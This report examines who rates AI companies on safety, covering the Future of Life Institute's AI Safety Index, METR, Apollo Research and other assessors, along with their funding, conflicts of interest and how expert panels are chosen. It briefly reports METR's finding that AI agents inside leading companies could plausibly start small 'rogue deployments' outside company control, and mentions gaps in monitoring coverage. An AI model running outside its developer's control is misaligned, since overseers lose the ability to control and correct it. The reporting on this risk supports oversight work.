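# Who rates AI safety: academic credentials, expert panels and the credibility of independent assessors

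## Who grades AI companies on safety, and on what authority

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, received the highest grade, a C+, in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Three of the nine companies graded failed: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies on safety without any legal mandate. It picked seven outside experts, gave them evidence that came mostly from what the companies had chosen to publish, and averaged their grades. There are reasons to doubt the results. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.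 Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own.

Several private organisations now grade, test or review AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. They think publishing more would not close the gap, because companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise. Many of these authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but their description of the gap is still the fullest available.

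### The basic terms

An *assessor* is an organisation outside an AI company that judges the company's safety practices or its models. Most of the companies assessed are *frontier developers*, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many of the companies assessed publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Five of the nine companies in the Index have one, and the institute's first recommendation to the other four is to publish one.

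Safety is too broad to grade directly, so assessors break it into *indicators*, single items on which they can compare companies. The Index has 37, ranging from watermarks on AI output to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. A *rubric* is a set of written criteria for assigning scores.

*Audit* is the word people use most loosely. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit in their sense does both, assesses the company against a standard, and requires deep access to non-public information. The AI Safety Index is not an audit by this definition. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what individual companies claim and has to assume that their official reports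 are truthful.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. They were still willing to count one review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR itself had declined to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it ran them under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

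The last term is *regulatory standing*, meaning a power or role that the law gives an assessor, for example by requiring companies to submit to its assessments. Almost none of the organisations that judge frontier developers have this standing.

### Four kinds of assessor

Assessors differ in what they examine and how they judge the evidence. Some organisations do more than one kind of work, so it is better to classify the activities than the organisations.

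Expert panels grade AI companies on public evidence. The leading example is the AI Safety Index, whose *convenor*, the Future of Life Institute, gathers the evidence. Named experts then read it and grade the companies by their own judgement.

Raters apply a published rubric. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose, and the nonprofit SaferAI rates their safety frameworks. The work of raters and panels sometimes overlaps. For its chapter on safety frameworks, the institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but left all the scoring to its own reviewers, who decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

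Some assessors judge safety by testing the models. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each of four models with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have found problems that developers then fixed.

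Some AI companies invite outside reviewers to read internal documents, examine internal systems and talk to staff. METR conducts these reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, conducts them at OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why even a very good test would not make the other three kinds unnecessary. A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the worst outcomes could begin during that use. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs, and no test of the finished product measures those procedures.

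Apollo was becoming an inside assessor when it wrote this, so the argument serves its interests. But an earlier finding also supports the argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside the leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run outside the company's control, though not in a form that would be hard to stop. METR reached this conclusion with direct access to non-public information, and no one could have reached it with only a subscription to the product.

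The International AI Safety Report, an official counterpart to independent company ratings, summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do and the dangers it brings. The report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About thirty countries nominated members to its advisory panel. It doesn't grade companies, so none has a bad grade to contest, and much of its authority comes from the governments behind it. Some experts work on both official and independent assessments. Yi Zeng of Renmin University, one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, also serves on a United Nations advisory body on AI. He brings the same expertise to both roles, but an intergovernmental organisation appointed him only to the second.

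### What an assessor without regulatory standing lacks

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to the company, and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it at any time. A bank has no such power over its supervisor. Gyges wrote a month before the access began and could not judge how it would work in practice, but the objection still applies because Amodei's pledge is voluntary.

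Assessors who stay outside the companies can lack evidence. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a 35-question survey in April 2026 and got five back. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and xAI failed to submit for the first time since the Index began. The institute could do little except lower their scores on one of the Index's 37 indicators, which covers whether a company answers the survey.

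Assessors also need no licence. Anyone with a website can publish a scorecard of AI companies, and an author whose work is careless risks only their reputation. Assessors owe no defined legal duty to the people who use their verdicts. No statute specifies, for example, what the Future of Life Institute owes to a hospital that picks a chatbot by its grade. States have begun to legislate on audits, and Illinois's SB 315 is the furthest along, but its audit duty does not start until 2028 and it gives the present scorecards no new role.

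An assessor has to earn whatever authority the law does not give it. It needs companies to cooperate, and Brundage and colleagues describe how fragile that makes its position. Evaluators depend on a company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and they usually work under one-off private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when an assessment of non-public material happens, what it covers and what comes out. The assessor also needs readers who will act on its verdict, because otherwise a company has little reason to care about it.

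Legal backing alone does not make oversight reliable. Company auditors had a legal role at Enron, and aviation has certification rules, yet Brundage and colleagues cite Enron's collapse and the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as failures of such systems. In the Boeing case, regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. By contrast, their example of Underwriters Laboratories, a private product-testing organisation, shows that companies will volunteer and pay for certification when customers avoid products without a trusted outside mark. An AI assessor could in principle gain the same influence through buyers, but only once they start to avoid companies that do badly or refuse to take part.

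Having no legal role also has one advantage, which is that an assessor can grade companies without their permission. The Future of Life Institute failed DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI even though none of them had answered its questions. A reviewer who works inside a company under contract can judge only the companies that agree to let it in.

### From public scorecards to inside access

In three years outside assessment has gone from scoring published documents to working inside company offices.

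- **October 2023.** Stanford researchers published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. A second edition followed in May 2024.
- **Late 2024.** The Future of Life Institute brought out the first AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded six companies. Anthropic came top with a C, the other five got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes.
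- **October 2025.** METR published its review of a pilot report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. This is the review that Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits.
- **May 2026.** METR's Frontier Risk Report appeared. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part, and had allowed more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.
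- **July 2026.** The AI Safety Index reached its fourth edition, now with nine companies.
- **September 2026.** Amodei made his pledge, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched it on 12 September. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.
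- **15 October 2026.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.
- **16 November 2026.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.
- **6 December 2026.** The six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.

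The government's role was to host a promise, on terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that makes such a promise can also scale it back, and critics say OpenAI has already done so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the company's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered two months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge but credited OpenAI for voluntarily letting in capable assessors.

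### The chain of trust behind a grade

Anyone who relies on a C+ for safety also relies on the people and arrangements behind it, and a weakness in any one of them can make the grade unreliable.

An assessor's credibility depends partly on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard, the German payments company, to show what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Credibility also depends on who chooses the judges. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, picks its own panel. What the judges know matters as much as who they are, since a professor who understands neural networks may have no particular skill at reading a corporate charter. Judges may also have ties to the people they judge. METR acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

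The institute publishes average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether seven people agreed on a C+ or split widely around it. A score can also be no better than the evidence the reviewers saw. The Index's reviewers relied mostly on public evidence, while METR had much more access to non-public evidence at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

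Somebody should also check the assessors. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an assessor's accreditation, though no such accreditation existed when they wrote.

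## Legal form and funding of the assessors

Donations fund most independent assessment of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, METR and Transluce are nonprofits, as is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers. Apollo Research is a company, as is Gray Swan, a startup that tests how well AI models resist attack.

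A nonprofit has no owners to share its profits, but it can still sell goods and services. In an appeal for donations, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to grow this into a sustainable business. Apollo Research (2026) left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. Apollo expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply.

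The organisations differ in how much they reveal about their donors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sets the most useful example by listing the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. METR names many donors but gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether it depends heavily on one of them. AVERI also names its donors, and none provides a majority of its money, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*. SaferAI scores companies on their openness about risk and ought to disclose more about its own funding. In a grant application on the funding platform Manifund, it disclosed only that it has several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field.

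The table draws mainly on the organisations' own accounts, including the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. A dash means unknown, not none.

| Organisation | Legal form | Start and founders | Main funders | Products and paid work | Free access or credits | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | US nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | 2014; Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, part of it an endowment | — | — | 2026, with accounts for 2025 (Future of Life Institute) |
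| SaferAI | Nonprofit | 2023; Siméon Campos | Undisclosed funders in AI safety | — | — | About 2025 (Manifund) |
| METR | US nonprofit | Independent since 2023; Beth Barnes | The Audacious Project, foundations, individuals, UK AI Security Institute | Small contract with the European AI Office; no money from AI companies | Model access and "significant free tokens" | 2026 (METR) |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | 2023; Marius Hobbhahn and others | Investors led by 50Y; some philanthropy | Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents | — | January to August 2026 (Apollo Research) |
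| Transluce | US nonprofit | 2024; Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann | Donations; about 20% earned revenue | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents; contract with the EU AI Office | Early access to OpenAI's o3 for testing | About the end of 2025 (Transluce) |
| Gray Swan | Private company | 2024; Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou | — | Tests of models' resistance to attack | — | January 2026 (Brundage and colleagues) |
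| AVERI | US nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | 2025; Miles Brundage and others | Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, AI Underwriting Company, AI company staff | Does not sell audits | Credits offered by Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab | January 2026 (Brundage) |

Most of these budgets are small next to those of the companies under assessment. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years. Transluce wanted $11 million for a year. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was looking for around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026.

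### When the assessed company pays

In the most direct arrangement, a company chooses an assessor, agrees the scope and fee, opens a model for testing and receives the findings. The company can punish an unwelcome finding by hiring a more lenient assessor for its next model, without taking back any of the fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who compete for such contracts may drift into rubber-stamping, perhaps without noticing.

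Contracts can also keep findings from the public. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that also consults for outside clients. In *We are committed to transparency*, it explains that non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models. It refuses agreements that would limit what it can say about released models. A client can therefore fix a fault before release, and outsiders may never learn of it.

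METR accepts no fees, but it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text for which companies normally charge. It uses them for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. The credits offered to AVERI are a similar benefit in kind. Donors could pay for METR's tokens on a public model, but only the developer can grant early access to an unreleased one. An assessor that takes no company money can therefore still have a reason to soften its conclusions.

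### What credit ratings show

Credit rating agencies have been charging the companies they rate for half a century, long enough for economists to measure the effects. When John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, investors paid for them. The agencies switched to charging the bonds' issuers in the early 1970s. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, and the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 had left issuers anxious to prove that their debts were sound. Regulators also restricted many banks and insurers to highly rated bonds, which gave issuers another reason to want a rating.

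The two largest agencies began charging issuers instead of investors in different years, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds before and after the second change. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors, but its ratings rose to the level of Moody's once it charged issuers too. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. But the rise appeared only among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit quality, where a conflict of interest would be expected to have the most effect.

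The best-known failure came with mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The agencies' models had badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, but the fee arrangement also contributed. A few investment banks brought the agencies much of this business and could take a deal elsewhere if they disliked the rating. AI assessors also have few potential customers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an assessor that offends one of them loses a large part of its market.

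The analogy fails in other ways. Bond issuers needed a rating from somebody, whereas a frontier developer can usually sell its models without any outside assessment, so its threat to abandon assessment altogether is stronger than any the issuers could make. The evidence on fees is also of little use in judging an organisation like METR, which charges none. The most worrying difference is that an AI assessor's inflated verdicts could go unexposed for years. Bonds default often enough to show eventually which agency has been too generous, but catastrophic AI failures would be rare.

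### Selling other services

An assessor may assess a company for free and still want to sell it other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Apollo Research is the assessor most exposed to this problem. According to its *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. It also sells Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents, and gives priority to customers at the frontier of building or using such agents. A developer unhappy with an evaluation could decline to buy Watcher, and Apollo's investors could refuse to invest more if its evaluations drove customers away. But Apollo also has an incentive to report alarming findings about AI agents, because they are good advertising for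 Watcher.

Apollo has tried to limit its investors' influence. It reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats when Apollo announced the change, so the other two directors could outvote him.

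Transluce has a milder version of the same conflict. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Docent, its tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, as do METR and Apollo. Transluce argues that donations let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. That is plausible while donors supply four fifths of its money, but it plans to earn more.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies keep funding their assessors but no longer choose them. Each leading developer would pay a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (they suggest 0.05%) into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and choose and pay them. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period, so that none grew too close to one developer, and give them a protected way to report interference.

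At the time, the leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million is two thirds of what METR wanted for its three main lines of work in 2026.

The plan's main attraction is that no company could cut off an individual assessor's funding. But any company could stop contributing to the fund, because payments are voluntary. Under the proposal, the first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and industry would have some input on who qualifies, so an assessor that every developer disliked might struggle to get on the list. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their money, and a regulator could deal with industry's influence by running the fund itself. Brundage and colleagues mention both options but don't recommend any one payment model, because there is little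 evidence yet on how well the alternatives work.

Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI. SaferAI could benefit from such a fund, but the institute refuses money from AI companies and would have to change its rules to benefit.

Companies already distribute some safety funding through outside organizations. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, and had another charity administer the grant. That money pays for research, however, and research grants rarely lead to a public assessment of the donor.

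### Insurers and investors

Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜVs, grew out of insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An insurer that covers AI failures could similarly require an assessment before selling a policy, choose or approve the assessor, and set the premium based on the result. As Kahn describes, insurers could also require firms that rely on AI for important business processes to provide audits of its developers.

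Here the insurer pays the assessor, and it usually wants to hear bad news because it pays when things go wrong. A harsh finding raises the premium or ends the cover, and the assessor keeps the insurer as a client. But the insurer is only interested in the losses it covers. If its policy excludes AI catastrophes, or it could never pay for one, it has little reason to fund a search for them. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the global scale of AI risks makes insurance harder than for cars, and they want clear liability laws to support it.

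Investors have a less reliable interest in the truth. They want an honest assessment when deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company. Once they own the shares, a damaging report costs them money if it is published, and they may prefer to deal with the problem quietly. Brundage told Kahn that shareholders could sue a listed company if it failed to hire auditors and a safety problem later lowered its share price. Anthropic is now listed, so it has this reason to hire auditors.

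For now, insurers fund assessors mostly through donations. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, donated to AVERI because audits could check compliance with standards the insurer was writing. AVERI therefore has a donor with a commercial interest in the auditing it promotes.

### The case against philanthropy

Donors normally commit money for a year or two, then decide whether to give again. They can also punish unwelcome findings. A company hopes to hear that its model is safe, but donors who fear an AI catastrophe may be more disappointed to hear that the danger is small, so their money could bias an assessor towards alarm. METR's Frontier Risk Report is some evidence against this, since it concluded that AI agents could not yet start a rogue deployment that would be hard to stop.

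An endowment removes most of a donor's leverage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy* reports that the institute sold them for about $500 million. Buterin has since told the institute several times that he objects to its turn towards political campaigning. He attached no conditions to the gift and has no role in the institute's decisions, so he has little power to change its course.

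The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, and did only limited fundraising. Almost no other assessor could risk displeasing its largest donor as much. That freedom also means the institute answers to very few people, chiefly its five directors.

The other nonprofits draw on a small circle of funders. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, recommended a grant to SaferAI through Manifund even though he thought its leadership was inexperienced. Funders who share an outlook may support good work, but they are also likely to share blind spots, so a second assessor funded by the same circle is a weaker check on the first than it appears.

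### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is one of Anthropic's largest early investors. He led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and his stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). Anthropic makes up most of his wealth, according to the Estonian business daily Äripäev (*Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka*).

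Jaan Tallinn has sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since its founding, still has a vote there, and has donated to the institute in the past. In an earlier version of the account of its finances, the institute said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". In the current version, it describes him as one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules.

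The institute refuses donations from Anthropic, but the fortune of one of its directors, Tallinn, depends on Anthropic's share price, and Anthropic came top in both the first and the latest AI Safety Index. There is no evidence that Tallinn influenced either result. Outside reviewers set the grades, and a C+ does little to promote the company. He also told the BBC in December 2026 that the training of new AI models "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*), and a halt would threaten the value of his own shares. But his stake could matter more for the ranking than for the overall severity of the grades, because Anthropic can gain from ranking first even if every company does badly. The Index would be easier to trust if the institute kept him out of all decisions about it and said so beside the grades.

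Other assessors have indirect links to the same company. METR accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money has come mainly from Tallinn. AVERI has received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Like Tallinn, he worries that AI is advancing too fast.

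Assessors may receive much more of this money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $150 billion at the opening price in November 2026, as InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) reported. Many of the company's 5,300 employees have also become rich, and some are likely to fund work on AI risk. METR's rules bar donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but not necessarily donations from former employees, even those who keep their shares. AVERI already accepts gifts from current staff below executive level.

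## How expert reviewers are chosen

The Future of Life Institute chose seven reviewers for the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, four of whom have served on every panel since the first in 2024.

| Reviewer | Main post | Field | Works in | Editions served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley | Technical | US | All four |
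| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Montreal | Technical | Canada | All four |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor of decision sciences, HEC Montréal | Technical | Canada | All four |
| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation | Governance | US | All four |
| Sharon Li | Associate professor of computer sciences, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Technical | US | December 2025, July 2026 |
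| Yi Zeng | Professor of AI, Renmin University of China | Technical and governance | China | December 2025, July 2026 |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Governance | UK | July 2026 |

All of the seven reviewers except Revanur hold university posts. Five do technical research, and one of them, Zeng, also works on governance. The institute says the panel reflects broad geographic diversity, but nobody on it works in continental Europe, where Mistral, the lowest-ranked company, is based. Zeng is the only reviewer based in China, and the Index grades three Chinese companies. None of the seven biographies mentions experience in auditing, law or computer security, although the evidence included whistleblowing policies and tests of models' hacking abilities. The institute concedes that the panel cannot cover every relevant field.

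Eleven people have served on the panel across the four editions. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, served only on the Future of Life Institute's 2024 panel of seven. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI alignment at MIT, joined in July 2025, when the panel had six members. Li and Zeng joined in December 2025, bringing it to eight. Hadfield-Menell then left, as did Jessica Newman, a Berkeley specialist in AI governance who had served from the start. In its 2026 report, the institute welcomed Trager and called the panel largely unchanged, but did not mention that two of the previous eight members had left.

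Changes to the panel make the Index harder to read as a record of progress. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 that December, when Li and Zeng joined, and fell to 0.47 in July 2026. Zeng may have had nothing to do with the rise, since the Future of Life Institute had also changed some indicators and added an explanation of Chinese regulation. Without each reviewer's grades, an outsider can't distinguish a change in the company from a change in the panel.

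### What the institute does not publish

The institute publishes the reviewers' names and biographies, and says it chooses them for their domain expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. In 2024 it added that it had favoured academics over people from industry to reduce possible conflicts, and that that year's reviewers had volunteered. It does not say in its 2026 report whether the current seven are paid.

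The institute also does not say who else it considered, whether anyone refused, who made the final choice or how it checked for conflicts of interest. It does not say how long reviewers serve or why they leave.

The most important omission is a record of who declined. Suppose the institute invited several experts who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and all of them declined. The panel would then lean towards concern through no fault of the institute. Without a record of refusals, readers could not tell whether this had happened or the institute had invited only people who shared its views.

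Because reviewers have no fixed term, they need a new invitation to serve again, and the institute can drop anyone between editions without explanation. There is no evidence that it has dropped anyone because of the grades they gave, but a published term would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

After picking the panel, the institute assigns reviewers to the parts of the Index that match their expertise. In its description of the method, it does not say who graded which part. If only governance specialists graded the chapter on company governance, two or three people would have set every company's grade in that chapter.

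### Nomination by governments

Each nation invited to the Bletchley Park summit can nominate one adviser to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, can each nominate one too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that 29 nations and all three organisations did so.

The report lists no required qualifications for nominees, and governments have nominated very different people. The first panel included the chief technology officer of Sony and an adviser at the US Commerce Department, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. China nominated Zeng, who now grades Chinese companies for the Future of Life Institute.

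A government can also leave its seat empty. In July 2025, as the planning phase for the 2026 edition ended, the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* still listed Australia as "awaiting nomination". Australia later filled its seat. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the 2026 panel.

These gaps do less damage than they would on a panel that graded companies, because the nominees do not write the report. The work goes through several stages:

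1. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, prepares drafts.
2. Outside specialists review the early versions.
3. The government nominees comment on a consolidated draft, alongside senior advisers, companies and civil society groups.
4. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Bengio and colleagues say the nominees provided only technical feedback. In their account of the process, they do not explain how the writers were chosen, so the selection of the people with the most influence over the text is about as opaque as the institute's.

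The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) handles disagreement more openly than the AI Safety Index. Under its principles, contributors should seek consensus, but the text can note dissenting views if they fail to reach it. A reviewer for the Index can offer a critical comment for publication but cannot put a dissenting grade on record.

### An open call with written criteria

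The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI. The panel has regulatory standing, unlike the reviewers for the Index. Its members can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model they suspect poses a risk across the EU.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* set the selection rules before anyone could apply. The European Commission first consults a board of member states on the number of seats, up to 60, and then invites applications from the public.

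The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, along with proven scientific impact. Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from model evaluation to measuring computing power. They could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one when they applied or during their term. They also had to fully declare relevant jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments, or the Commission would reject their application.

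Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU members and three others) should get at least one seat on the panel and may have no more than three, provided it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Their citizens must fill at least four fifths of the seats. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

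Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave early. The Commission publishes members' CVs and declarations of interests, and pays them for specific tasks that the AI Office requests.

The nationality rules shaped the European Commission's list of 60 members, which includes at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Sweden, reached the limit of three, so a fourth candidate from any of them could not be chosen, however strong. Eleven members come from outside the area, one short of the maximum.

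The independence rule covers contracts held by the expert but does not mention those held by the expert's employer. One member is Marius Hobbhahn, whose company, Apollo Research, tests models for developers. At least three others come from the small field of AI assessment: Charlotte Stix of Apollo, Miles Brundage of AVERI and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. The Commission held an open call and still chose people whose organisations work with developers, but outsiders can use the members' published declarations to examine those ties.

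### Appointment by the United Nations

The UN used an open call and a vote by governments to choose the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities and risks each year. Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats.

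The UN assessed candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields. It also sought a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, included people from developing countries, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members share a nationality. The UN has not explained how it weighed these aims against one another when choosing 40 people from 2,600 candidates.

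UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced his 40 candidates for the scientific panel on AI on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms eight days later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2, with two abstentions. The United States voted against the appointments because it considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two Americans among the candidates.

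Ukraine abstained over the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against that nominee alone. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the UN does not say whether it will publish the disclosures. The UN has no power to review or approve the panel's findings.

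### The procedures compared

| Panel | Who chooses | Criteria | Size | Term | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Domain expertise; no conflicts of interest | 7 | Not stated | Names and biographies |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, advisory panel | 29 governments, the UN, the OECD and the EU | None stated for nominees | 32 | Not stated | Names and nominating countries or bodies |
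| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | PhD or equivalent; expertise in one of eight areas; independence from AI providers; nationality and gender rules | 60 | Two years, renewable | Names, CVs, declarations of interests and full selection rules |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes after an open call; General Assembly appoints | Expertise, with a balance of disciplines, regions, genders and levels of development | 40 | Three years | Names, general criteria, number of applicants and the vote |

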